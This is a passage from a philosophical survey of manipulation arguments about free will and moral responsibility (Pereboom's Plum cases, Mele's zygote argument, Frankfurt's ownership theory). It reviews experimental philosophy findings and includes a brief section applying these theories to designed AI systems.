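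Bypassing does not explain what is wrong in Ernie's case. The dean's brainwashers bypassed capacities that Beth already had, but Ernie had no capacities to bypass or values to destroy when Diana assembled the zygote. He later acquired his values as the shopkeeper did, by living with them and deciding which to keep, and Diana's plan depends on his doing this. He also had the kind of childhood that Fischer and Ravizza require.

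A view like Bratman's is in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Bratman could excuse people whose manipulators have broken the links between their present minds and their pasts. But it notes that a programme installed early in someone's life, as in Pereboom's Case 2, could include the lasting commitments that Bratman thinks are important. Diana could likewise ensure that Ernie makes plans, keeps to them and builds his life around them. A compatibilist who wants to say that something is wrong with Ernie's history must identify something other than a break in it or a failure to use his own judgement.

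In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that John and Mary conceive Ernie in the usual way, but with a specific intention about something he will do thirty years later. Their intention seems completely irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible when he does it. Fischer thinks the same is true of the intentions of anyone who brings Ernie into being. That includes Diana, who creates Ernie's zygote in the original argument, so her intentions do not excuse him either.

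The comparison isn't exact, because John and Mary can only hope, whereas Diana knows what will happen and chooses the zygote accordingly. But this is a difference in Diana's power over who comes to exist. Once the zygote exists, Ernie has the same thoughts and makes the same choices for the same reasons as he would if the same atoms had come together by chance. Fischer therefore seems right that Diana's purpose cannot excuse Ernie by itself. An incompatibilist can accept this and conclude that the Ernie who came about by chance is not responsible either.

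### Whether another person's plan makes a difference

Other compatibilists disagree with Fischer and think that the manipulator's will is what matters. In *On the manipulator‑focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) identify a family of such theories, which hold that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility, whereas being subject to impersonal causes need not. De Marco and Cyr argue that all these theories face a range of difficulties.

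The idea is attractive because it fits how people talk about manipulation. We call its victims puppets or tools, which implies that someone is using them, whereas no one plans what natural causes make us do. A theory of this kind also gives compatibilists the verdicts many of them want, since Plum could be excused in Cases 1 and 2 but not in Case 4, and Ernie could be excused while his neighbours were not.

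Pereboom's undesigned machine is an obvious problem for the view that only another person's will can excuse Plum, and Mele has suggested a force field that plays the same part. On that view, Plum is fully to blame when the machine makes his reasoning egoistic, although it affects him exactly as a manipulator would. One could reply that we excuse him in that case for a separate reason, as we might excuse somebody after a brain injury. But if an abnormal cause is enough to excuse Plum when nobody intended the result, it is presumably enough when somebody did, and we then don't need the manipulator's will to explain why we excuse him.

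Suppose that in the zygote story Diana makes two identical zygotes and places them in identical universes, one because she wants the event to happen and the other only to practise her technique. The two men who grow from them, both called Ernie, will live exactly the same lives. If Diana's purpose matters, the first Ernie is not to blame for his act and the second is, because of what Diana wanted thirty years earlier. The second Ernie could fairly complain. It is even harder to believe that only one of them owns the act, since both act from the same values.

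Diana's purpose does affect how we should judge *her*. If the event is a crime, she shares responsibility for it with Ernie, and she is in no position to reproach him for doing what she designed him to do, though his victim is. Frankfurt's suggestion that two people can each be fully responsible for the same result seems to fit their case better than the idea that Diana's guilt removes Ernie's.

### Reasoning back from the ordinary case

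If no difference between Plum's four cases matters, a compatibilist has to take the hard line. McKenna does this by starting from Case 4. He says that, before we hear any argument, it is not clear that an ordinary person whose actions are determined is *not* responsible. If the cases are alike in every relevant way, the same must be true of Cases 3, 2 and 1. So we should not be confident that Plum is not responsible, even when the neuroscientists press their button. Pereboom needs the same premise, but he starts from Case 1 and reasons towards Case 4.

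In reply, as Caruso explains, Pereboom distinguishes three initial attitudes towards Case 4. A *resolute compatibilist* denies that determinism is an apparent threat to responsibility. A *confirmed agnostic* thinks it unclear whether Plum is responsible and considers the inquiry closed. A *neutral inquirer* is also undecided, but is open to considerations that might clarify the matter. Pereboom thinks the third attitude is the rational one. A neutral inquirer might find Case 1 clarifying and become convinced that ordinary determined people are not responsible. In his view, McKenna's argument works only for the confirmed agnostic, who has ruled out learning from the example.

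Pereboom is right that an open-minded person may change her mind about Case 4 after thinking about Case 1, but she may also change her mind about Case 1 when she notices how much it has in common with Case 4. Which way she should revise her beliefs depends on how firm her judgement about the button is, and Pereboom's own repairs have made it less firm. He concedes that the argument is not "rationally coercive". He offers it chiefly to people who have not yet taken a side, and he does not claim that a compatibilist whose intuitions differ from his is irrational.

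Coates defends the hard line more directly, arguing that compatibilism is more plausible than the premises of the manipulation argument, so we should keep compatibilism and accept that some manipulated people are responsible. He admits that this may convince only those who are already compatibilists. The hard line also becomes less believable as the manipulation gets cruder. It is easier to believe that Ernie is responsible, after thirty years of thinking for himself, than to believe the same of a man who would have spared White if nobody had pressed a button a moment earlier.

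In *A new approach to manipulation arguments* (2011), Patrick Todd argues that incompatibilists have made their task harder than necessary by trying to show that a manipulated person is not responsible at all. It is enough if manipulation makes someone *less* to blame. Suppose that Plum in Case 1 deserves even slightly less blame than a murderer usually would. If Case 4 does not differ from it in any relevant way, then determinism slightly reduces everyone's blame, which most compatibilists deny. To resist, a hard-liner would have to say that the scientists' interference makes no difference to how much blame Plum deserves. This is much harder to believe than the claim that he is still to blame.

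In the case of the undesigned machine, Plum still seems less to blame than usual, even though there is nobody to share the blame with. A compatibilist therefore cannot fully explain our reaction by saying that we are noticing how much blame the scientists deserve, and that their share need not reduce Plum's. A better reply is that Case 1 differs slightly from Case 4. Without the button, Plum's usual level of egoism would not have led him to kill White, so the murder reveals somewhat less about him than it would if he had been that egoistic all along. Hume could accept this, as could Arpaly and Schroeder, who allow an action to express more or less of a person. The reply doesn't work for Case 2 or for Ernie, since nobody has raised their egoism above its usual level. In those cases the hard-liner has to deny that blame should be reduced at all, but the feeling that it should be is also weaker.

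The most defensible position for a compatibilist seems to be a mixed one, with the soft line about Beth and the Plum of 2001, whose capacities somebody has bypassed or suppressed, and the hard line about Ernie. This is roughly Fischer's position. A compatibilist who takes it must give up the judgement, which many people share, that a person whose whole life went according to someone else's plan cannot deserve blame for it. But she does not have to say that two men with identical minds and lives differ in what they deserve because of what a goddess intended.

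### Determinism, or luck in who one is

Mickelson denies what both sides have so far assumed, that if Ernie and Plum are not responsible, determinism is the reason. She concludes that the original zygote argument is invalid. (Kristin Mickelson and Kristin Demetriou are the same philosopher, who had already made a similar criticism of the four-case argument.) Mele's premises imply at most that normal people in a deterministic universe are not free, which doesn't show that they are unfree *because* their universe is deterministic. Similarly, nobody who lives in a town with strict parking rules can fly, but the parking rules are not the reason. To tell whether determinism is the obstacle, we need to know what best explains why Ernie isn't free.

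Mickelson's rival explanation is constitutive luck. Ernie did not create himself in the way freedom would require, and deterministic laws are not why. Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023), in *A Companion to Free Will*, contrast this with *causal luck*, which concerns factors such as the remote past and the laws of nature. If Mickelson is right, Ernie's story supports the conclusion of Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, that nobody could be free or ultimately responsible in any universe. Incompatibilism, understood as the view that determinism is what takes our freedom away, would then be false.

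We can test this explanation by changing the story. Suppose the laws of Diana's universe give Ernie only a 99 per cent chance of doing what she wants, and he does it. Anyone who thought he was not responsible before will probably still think so, although nothing now determines what he does. This suggests that the original judgement was not about determinism. Libertarians can object that the remaining 1 per cent is the wrong kind of chance. Kane, for example, wants indeterminism in the choices that set a person's will. But Ernie lacks that kind of indeterminism whether or not determinism is true.

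Pereboom can accept most of this. He thinks people lack the control over the sources of their actions that basic desert requires, whether their decisions are causally determined or partly a matter of chance. In his view only an agent who could cause decisions without being caused to make them would have that control, and he doubts that our best physical theories leave room for one. His scepticism about basic desert therefore survives Mickelson's criticism better than his explanation of the four cases does. He says that Plum is not responsible because factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision, but on Pereboom's own view the explanation may not need to mention causal determination.

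Another explanation is less threatening to compatibilists. *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* argues that lacking control over the constitution of one's own zygote undermines responsibility only under special initial conditions that make it possible for somebody to manipulate the agent's behaviour. Whether these conditions occur does not depend on whether determinism is true, so on this view we can excuse Ernie without excusing everyone else. But the view has a problem similar to that of the theories about the manipulator's will, because an Ernie who came about by chance would be exactly like the one Diana made.

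If constitutive luck explains these cases, incompatibilists lose one of their best arguments that determinism in particular is a threat. Compatibilists gain little, because a person can own a choice completely and still have been lucky or unlucky in the character that produced it. To answer Mele, they need to reject the demand for self-creation, as they did to answer Galen Strawson. This explanation fits the separability claim fairly well, because Ernie's act expresses his values whether the chance of his doing it was 99 or 100 per cent, and the doubts about him concern what he deserves.

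### Systems that really are designed

Diana and the neuroscientists are fictional, but engineers do design artificial systems to behave in chosen ways, and several recent authors have applied theories of free will to such systems. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that free will requires three things: an agent with goals and beliefs, alternative possibilities, and control by the agent's mental states over its actions. Unlike Frankfurt, he keeps alternatives in the definition, and he thinks Luther could have done otherwise, though only by abandoning his values. List argues that a system running on deterministic algorithms can have alternatives too. Only one continuation is possible given the exact state of every circuit, but several may be possible given only the system's beliefs and goals, which many different circuit states could realise. He thinks the description in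 terms of beliefs and goals is the one that matters for choice. He would not attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can explain its moves just as well without treating it as an agent, and he holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. None of his three conditions concerns where an agent's goals came from, so a designed system could meet them.

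Compatibilists have to distinguish manipulation from mere determinism, and *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) proposes a similar distinction for future digital agents. Such an agent would change freely if the changes came from within and were coherent with its "Personality Frame", a stable core of reasoning capacities, preferences and higher-order goals, but not if its programmers overrode that core. This distinguishes the agent's own development from what the dean did to Beth. But designers would presumably have supplied the first version of the core, much as Diana supplied Ernie's zygote, so Sekatskaya also seems to have to take the hard line about Ernie.

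In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses the idea of guidance control to reach a more sceptical view. Developers often train a system to produce answers that a second, fixed model of human preferences scores highly. Spizzirri argues that such a system responds to the scores and not to the moral reasons they were supposed to track, even if its answers during training exactly match those of a system sensitive to moral reasons. The objection would apply equally if the system's algorithms were random, because it concerns what the system responds to. Spizzirri acknowledges having no criteria yet for telling real responsiveness to reasons from sophisticated imitation.

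A related question is whether people own what such systems write for them. In *The Intercepted Self*, a conceptual paper, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) point out that someone can now produce fluent text about a subject she doesn't understand, and that fewer of the choices that shape the text are hers. They ask whether she can take responsibility for it or feel that it is her own. They also discuss assistants that plan and act for a user, and say she should be able to recognise what the assistant does as something she would or could have done herself. Theories of ownership disagree about how much such recognition matters. If a traveller accepts an itinerary because it looks like one she would have made, she endorses it, and for Frankfurt that would be enough to make the plan hers. A historical theorist would also ask whether she used her own judgement when she accepted it.

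## What people judge in experiments, 2006 to 2026

Wolf expected her readers to doubt that JoJo is responsible, and Pereboom expects his to excuse Plum. Experimental philosophers have given stories like these to people who have never studied the subject, mostly American students and paid online participants, and counted their answers.

The answers show how people apply concepts such as blame and free will, but not whether determinism rules out responsibility, because most people might be wrong or inconsistent about that. They matter mainly because philosophers on both sides have claimed the support of common sense. Kane wrote that in his experience most ordinary people start out as "natural incompatibilists". Nahmias, Morris, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2006) argue in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* that a theory which conflicts with widely shared judgements needs other advantages to compensate.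 Libertarians ask us to believe in a special kind of indeterminism in human choices, and it is harder to see why we should want it if hardly anyone feels the conflict it is supposed to resolve.

### Wanting what one is forced to do

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested Frankfurt's idea with a story about a hijacking. Bill has found out that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers give Bill a pistol with one bullet and order him to shoot Frank, which he does. In one version, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and shoots him without reluctance. In the other, he has decided to forgive his wife and Frank, and he is horrified by what he does.

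The researchers also varied how much choice Bill has. In some versions, there are only three hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he might be able to resist. In others, there are eight hijackers, and they will kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. Seventy-two students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death. They held him more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank and when he had more choice.

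Some philosophers objected that Bill could have refused even with machine guns pointing at him. So in a second experiment, with 48 students, the researchers added a version in which the hijackers inject Bill with a drug that makes him obey. He watches his hand raise the gun and has no sense of moving it. The table gives the average ratings, combining both experiments in the first two columns.

| | Three distracted hijackers | Eight hijackers with machine guns | Drug |
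|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill wants to kill Frank** | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| **Bill does not want to** | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

The second experiment had six versions, so only about eight students read each one. In the versions where Bill was willing, he had also planned a murder before the hijackers appeared, and some students may have blamed him for the plan. "Responsible for Frank's death" could also mean only that Bill caused it, although students' answers to a set of questions about his blame and guilt followed the same pattern.

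The drug version fits Frankfurt's theory badly, even though it seems to offer the most dramatic support for it. The drug moves Bill's hand, and his wish to kill Frank has no effect. On Frankfurt's theory, neither version of Bill is responsible for the shooting, so students who gave the willing Bill a higher rating were probably judging what he wanted rather than what he did. Even his rating was below the middle of the scale.

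The machine-gun case is a better test because the willing Bill is like the Jones of Frankfurt's first example, who takes a threat seriously but acts for reasons he already had. The gap between the two Bills is largest here, at 1.7 points. But Frankfurt thought the threat made no difference to Jones's responsibility. In a third experiment, 48 Princeton students gave Bill a rating of 6.44 when he bought a gun and shot Frank with nobody forcing him. The comparison is rough, since the students were different and the story was somewhat different, but it suggests that people think ownership and freedom from constraint both matter.

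### Blame in a determined world

Hijackers and drugs interfere with people in ways that determinism need not. Nahmias and colleagues wanted to ask about determinism itself, but they had found that many students took the word to mean the opposite of free will. So they had to describe it without naming it, and they wrote three stories that did this for students at Florida State University who had never taken a philosophy course.

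In the first, twenty years before Jeremy is born, a supercomputer works out from the laws of nature and the state of the world that he will rob a certain bank at a certain time, and he does. In the second, a universe starts over and over from the same conditions, and each time Jill decides to steal the same necklace. In the third, the genes and upbringing of identical twins completely cause their values. Fred, whose adoptive family is selfish, keeps a wallet he finds, and Barney, whose adoptive family is kind, returns the one he finds.

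| Story | Acted of their own free will | Morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Jeremy** | 76% (robbing a bank), 68% (saving a child), 79% (going jogging) | 83% (robbing), 88% (saving) |
| **Jill** | 66% | 77% |
| **Fred and Barney** | 76% for both | 60% (Fred), 64% (Barney) |

If most people started out as incompatibilists, these numbers should be much lower. But the groups were small, with about 20 students for each version of Jeremy's story and about 35 for each question about the twins. Most students also thought the supercomputer was impossible and had to answer as if it existed. A reader of Jeremy's story may notice that the computer predicted the robbery but miss that earlier events made it inevitable, though this objection applies less to the other two stories.

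The researchers asked other groups whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. Two thirds said that he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but 62 per cent said that he could not have chosen to leave the child. Most people in another group thought he deserved praise for saving the child. This is roughly the asymmetry that Wolf built her theory on, in which blame requires alternatives but praise does not. The evidence is only suggestive, because no student answered both questions.

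Nichols and Knobe (2007) showed in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* how easily such results can change. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so if John decides to have French fries, he had to make that decision. Universe B is the same except that human decisions are not completely caused. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

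Some students then read that a man in Universe A burns down his house and kills his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 per cent said that he is fully morally responsible. Others were asked the abstract question of whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. The researchers also tried a one-sentence version of the story, in case the long one had made people forget about determinism, and half the students still said that the killer could be responsible.

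Nichols and Knobe suggested that most people hold an incompatibilist theory, but that a vivid crime makes them angry enough to blame the criminal anyway. To check that anger was the cause, and not just the mention of a particular person, they compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most people said both could be. Each group had only about 22 students.

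Anger seems unlikely to be the main explanation, however. Jogging doesn't make people angry, yet 79 per cent of the Florida students said that Jeremy jogged of his own free will. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined the results of many such studies in 2014 and found that the amount of emotion a story aroused had little effect on judgements about free will. The wording may matter as much as the emotion. The Utah students were asked whether someone in Universe A could be *fully* responsible, just after reading that his decisions had to happen and that decisions in the other universe did not. A student might doubt that he was fully responsible and still think that he deserved some blame.

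Nichols and Knobe also told 19 people about the conflict between the two kinds of answer and asked which they would keep. Ten kept the principle that nobody in Universe A is responsible and nine kept the judgement that the killer is, but the sample is too small to show which answer most people would keep.

In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues put the abstract question to students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia, and most in every group gave the incompatibilist answer. In a larger study, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries about particular wrongdoers. People tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even when he had no alternative or was not the ultimate source of what he did. American, European and Middle Eastern participants blamed him more when he was the ultimate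 source, but this mattered much less to Asian participants. So people outside the United States also seem to answer abstract and concrete questions differently, but the demand for an ultimate source, on which Kane and Galen Strawson rely, may be stronger in some cultures than in others.

### Whether people confuse being determined with being bypassed

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, think many apparently incompatibilist answers come from mistaking determinism for fate. Someone reading about Universe A might excuse the killer only because she concludes that he would have burned down his house whatever he had wanted or decided. Murray and Nahmias use the term *bypassing* to mean that what people think and want has no effect on what they do. Mele used the same word for processes that give people values without using their capacities for judgement.

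Murray and Nahmias described to participants either Universe A or a universe that keeps starting again. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, whether people there could have free will, be fully responsible and deserve blame. They also rated whether people's decisions, wants and beliefs had no effect on what they did. The more participants agreed with these statements about bypassing, the less freedom and responsibility they allowed (a strong correlation of −0.73). The difference in blame between the two descriptions disappeared once the researchers took the answers about bypassing into account. They concluded that describing determinism reduces blame largely by making people think that the mind has no effect.

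Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, reply that this method assumes the causal order it was meant to establish. We can predict rain from wet roads as well as wet roads from rain, but it is the rain that causes the wet roads. Perhaps people first judge that nobody in Universe A is free, and then infer that decisions must make no difference there. Murray and Nahmias later tested this reversed order on their own data, and it passed too.

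To decide between the two explanations, Rose and Nichols recruited 66 people online and kept the answers of 60. All of them read about both universes, but some answered questions about A and others about B. The researchers used an algorithm to compare possible causal orders. The order that best fit the data was the reversed one, in which determinism leads people to deny responsibility, and this denial leads them to say that the mind has no effect. Sixty people is a small sample for this purpose. The method also cannot rule out that some other belief, which the study did not measure, produced both kinds of answer.

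Other results are harder for Murray and Nahmias to explain. If people confused determinism with fate, they should make the same mistake about everything. But they say that in a deterministic universe a volcano's eruption still depends on what happens beforehand, a computer's output still depends on its program, and people's emotions still affect their facial expressions. In later studies Rose and Nichols found that many people deny that anyone in such a universe makes decisions, though most accept that people there can add numbers. Someone who thinks there are no decisions will naturally agree that decisions have no effect. One of the four bypassing statements, that people have "no control over what they do", is also ambiguous, because an incompatibilist who understands determinism might accept it.

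In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) thinks people hold the extreme view that determinism would destroy ordinary human agency. He concludes that this view is not a confusion that better questions would remove. He cites studies in which people said that someone in a deterministic universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it.

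These people would not accept the table of four refusals at the dinner. They think a determined guest could drink the wine because of a craving, but could not stand by her resolution and refuse it. If so, they don't separate ownership from determinism as Frankfurt did, because they think determinism takes away the actions that are most a person's own. This doesn't count against the philosophical claim that the two can be separated, and Frankfurt could even welcome the result. If people object to determinism because they imagine it would leave them unable to resist their cravings, they are afraid of losing ownership.

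People may also have no settled view. Sam Murray (not the Murray who worked with Nahmias) replied to Knobe with results from his study with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis. A fair number of their participants gave contradictory answers, agreeing both that a person would act in a certain way no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would choose not to, even if everything before his decision had been the same. Knobe takes such contradictions to show that people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do. Murray suspects that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism, in which case there is no common-sense view for either side to claim.

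Both sides can cite studies in their favour, as *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* points out, and each has tried to explain away the other's. If Murray is right, it was a mistake to count any of these answers as support for either side. Even on Knobe's view, a philosopher can't use the answers to shift the burden of proof, because the same people supply evidence for both sides.

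### Why people excuse the manipulated

People judge manipulation more consistently. The researchers who wrote Jeremy's story also ran pilot studies about a man whose brain somebody had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Nearly everyone said he was neither free nor responsible, though most people had said the opposite about Jeremy. Pereboom thinks no difference between such cases matters, so it is important to know what people are responding to when they judge them differently.

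In "What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?" (2012), Chandra Sripada, whose theory bases the deep self on a person's cares, tested two explanations of why people excuse a victim of manipulation. The incompatibilist explanation is that he lacks ultimate control over what he does, and the compatibilist explanation is that the manipulation has damaged his mind. Sripada used a statistical model and found that people judged the victim unfree mainly because they believed he was acting on corrupted information and against his deep self, which favours the compatibilist explanation.

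This method has the weakness that Rose and Nichols found in the work on bypassing, since people who have already decided to excuse somebody may then say that the act was unlike him. The result applies more easily to Beth, whose new values conflict with her lifelong ones, than to Ernie, whose act fits everything he cares about. But it suggests a doubt about Plum. Pereboom *stipulates* that the murder is in character and that Plum endorses his motive. If readers who excuse Plum don't fully believe this when they hear about the neuroscientists, they may be judging a different case from the one Pereboom describes.

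In seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) varied features of manipulation, such as what the manipulator intended and whether the victim's mental states played any part. People's judgments of the victim's responsibility fell most when the manipulation bypassed those mental states. Determinism does not bypass them, so this result also supports compatibilists who look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

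Shaun Nichols draws on work by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw to argue that people respond to the presence of a manipulator. According to the review of his book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, incompatibilists who generalise from manipulators to impersonal causes have therefore misread the intuition they rely on. Nichols may well be right about what prompts the reaction, but theories that make the manipulator's will decisive have trouble justifying that reaction. An incompatibilist can say that the manipulator merely draws attention to a lack of control that we usually overlook.

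### JoJo on trial

To test Wolf's judgement about JoJo, Faraci and Shoemaker gave 90 students at Bowling Green State University one of three stories, 30 to each, and asked how blameworthy the dictator in it was on a scale from 1 to 7. A dictator with no stated upbringing scored 5.8. Wolf's JoJo, whose country the story described as cut off from the outside world, scored 4.77, and no student thought he was blameless. In the third story, JoJo spends a year abroad at 21 and sees rulers treating their subjects with respect, but goes home and carries on as before. He scored 4.93.

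Wolf was wrong if she thought readers would generally excuse JoJo, but right that his upbringing counts in his favour. The third result surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had expected people to blame JoJo more once he knew of an alternative. Wolf could say that a man unaffected by a year abroad really is unable to see what is wrong with torture. Faraci and Shoemaker think people may instead regard his ignorance as stubborn but partly his own fault. They also suspect that 30 people per story were too few to reveal a difference. It would have helped to tell some participants plainly that JoJo *cannot* understand why torture is wrong, because Wolf's argument depends on this inability and the students may not have believed in it.

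### The good true self

The researchers in all these studies asked about freedom or blame. Other researchers have asked directly which part of a person is the real one, and their results are a bigger problem for theories of ownership.

These experiments developed from one that David Pizarro and colleagues published in 2003. People blamed a man less for smashing the window of a car parked too close to his own if he was overcome with rage than if he did it calmly. But they praised a man for giving his coat to a homeless person just as much if he was overcome with sympathy as if he did it calmly. Pizarro's group explained the difference by second-order desires. They proposed that people assume the first man would rather not be moved by rage, while the second is glad to be moved by sympathy. When the researchers changed what people were told about these desires, their praise and blame changed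 too, which closely fits Frankfurt's theory.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe then tested cases in which a person's endorsement is explicit. In one story, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and teaches people to resist same-sex attraction, but he is attracted to men himself. In the other, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is acceptable and teaches people to overcome negative feelings about it, but he has such feelings himself. Participants said whether Mark's feelings, his beliefs or both expressed his true self. Faraci and Shoemaker report the figures in *Good Selves, True Selves*.

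| Story | Who judged | Only his feelings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christian attracted to men** | Liberals | 57% | about 30% |
| | Conservatives | about 26% | about 42% |
| **Humanist with negative feelings** | Liberals | 38% | 43% |
| | Conservatives | 68% | about 20% |

In both stories, Mark disapproves of his feelings and works against them, so Frankfurt and Watson would both identify him with his beliefs. But participants' answers depended on whether they themselves approved of the feelings. Liberals were more likely to say that the attraction reflected Mark's true self, while conservatives were more likely to say this of the aversion. People tend to regard whatever they think is good in someone as that person's true self, which researchers call the good true self effect.

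The table also shows that at most about a third of any group chose Mark's beliefs alone, even assuming that everyone it leaves out did so. Moral judgement aside, people seem to think that feelings reveal more of a person than convictions do. This is a problem for Watson's theory in particular and lends some support to Sripada, who counts emotional responses as part of caring.

The effect does not seem to depend on an optimistic or American view of human nature. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Americans with a low opinion of other people show it too. They also found an effect of similar size among Americans and people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

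Faraci and Shoemaker looked for the effect in judgements of blame. They asked 307 online participants about Tom, a committed racist who sees a black man fall in the street. In two of the four versions he spits on the man, and in the other two he helps him up, against his own beliefs. Tom either grew up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism, or learned to respect all people equally and became a racist as an adult.

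People blamed Tom less for spitting when he had the isolated upbringing (5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.6 without it). They did not praise him less for helping (4.9 with that upbringing and 4.3 without it). Their answers about whether the act expressed his true self followed the same pattern, and statistically helped to explain the ratings of blame and praise. Like Huckleberry Finn, the Tom from the island who helps is acting against his own principles, and people give him credit for it, as Arpaly and Schroeder would.

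But the theory of a good true self does not explain everything here. The Tom with the better upbringing got far more blame for spitting than praise for helping, although people who think everybody is good deep down should be more willing to credit the good act. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that we give others the benefit of the doubt when something outside them, such as a bad childhood or a fit of rage, could explain what they did. Otherwise, they suggest, we take the bad act to be the person's own. The comparison suggests that people's belief in others' goodness has limits, though it is imperfect because only the Tom who chose racism for himself had visibly rejected what he was taught.

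### The reversed addict

Sandra, a hypothetical character, is the opposite of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She admires people who live for heroin, thinks theirs is the best life, and wants her desire for the drug to move her to take it. But whenever she is about to, an aversion stops her. She despises the aversion and wishes she could get rid of it.

By Frankfurt's test the two cases are alike, since each person rejects the motive that wins. If the addict's craving is not his own, then Sandra's aversion is not hers either. Yet the studies of Mark suggest that many people would say the real Sandra is the one averse to heroin and the real addict is the one who wishes to be free of it. If so, they are siding with the motive against taking heroin, whether or not the person endorses it.

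This matters because the unwilling addict is the main example that makes endorsement look like the basis of ownership. He rejects his craving, but the craving is also for something harmful, so the example can't show which of these facts makes it seem alien. Sandra's case separates them. If our judgement about the addict depends on our own opinion of heroin, it gives little support to Frankfurt's account, or to any other that decides ownership by what a person endorses. The effect also casts some doubt on the judgement about the boy from the abolitionist family who betrays Jim out of contempt. His contempt seemed plainly as much his own as Huck's sympathy was Huck's, but ordinary judges might well not treat the two alike.

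Defenders of endorsement can reply that the phrase "true self" misled the experimenters. When people speak of what somebody is really like deep down, they may mean what is best in her, or what she would come to value if she saw more clearly. Gorman had already distinguished a person's most authentic desires from the states that have authority to speak for her when she acts. Sandra's aversion might be authentic without having that authority. The reply is reasonable, but philosophers have often introduced ownership by appealing to this everyday talk of the real self, and they would have to explain it another way.

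The experiments on blame give them some support. Students held the Bill who wants to kill Frank more responsible than the Bill who was horrified. JoJo endorses torture, and nobody in the survey excused him entirely. If people attributed only good motives to the person himself, and blamed him only for what they attributed to him, endorsing an evil act would not make him more to blame. So endorsement appears to affect whom people hold responsible, even when people's own values decide which part of someone they call real.
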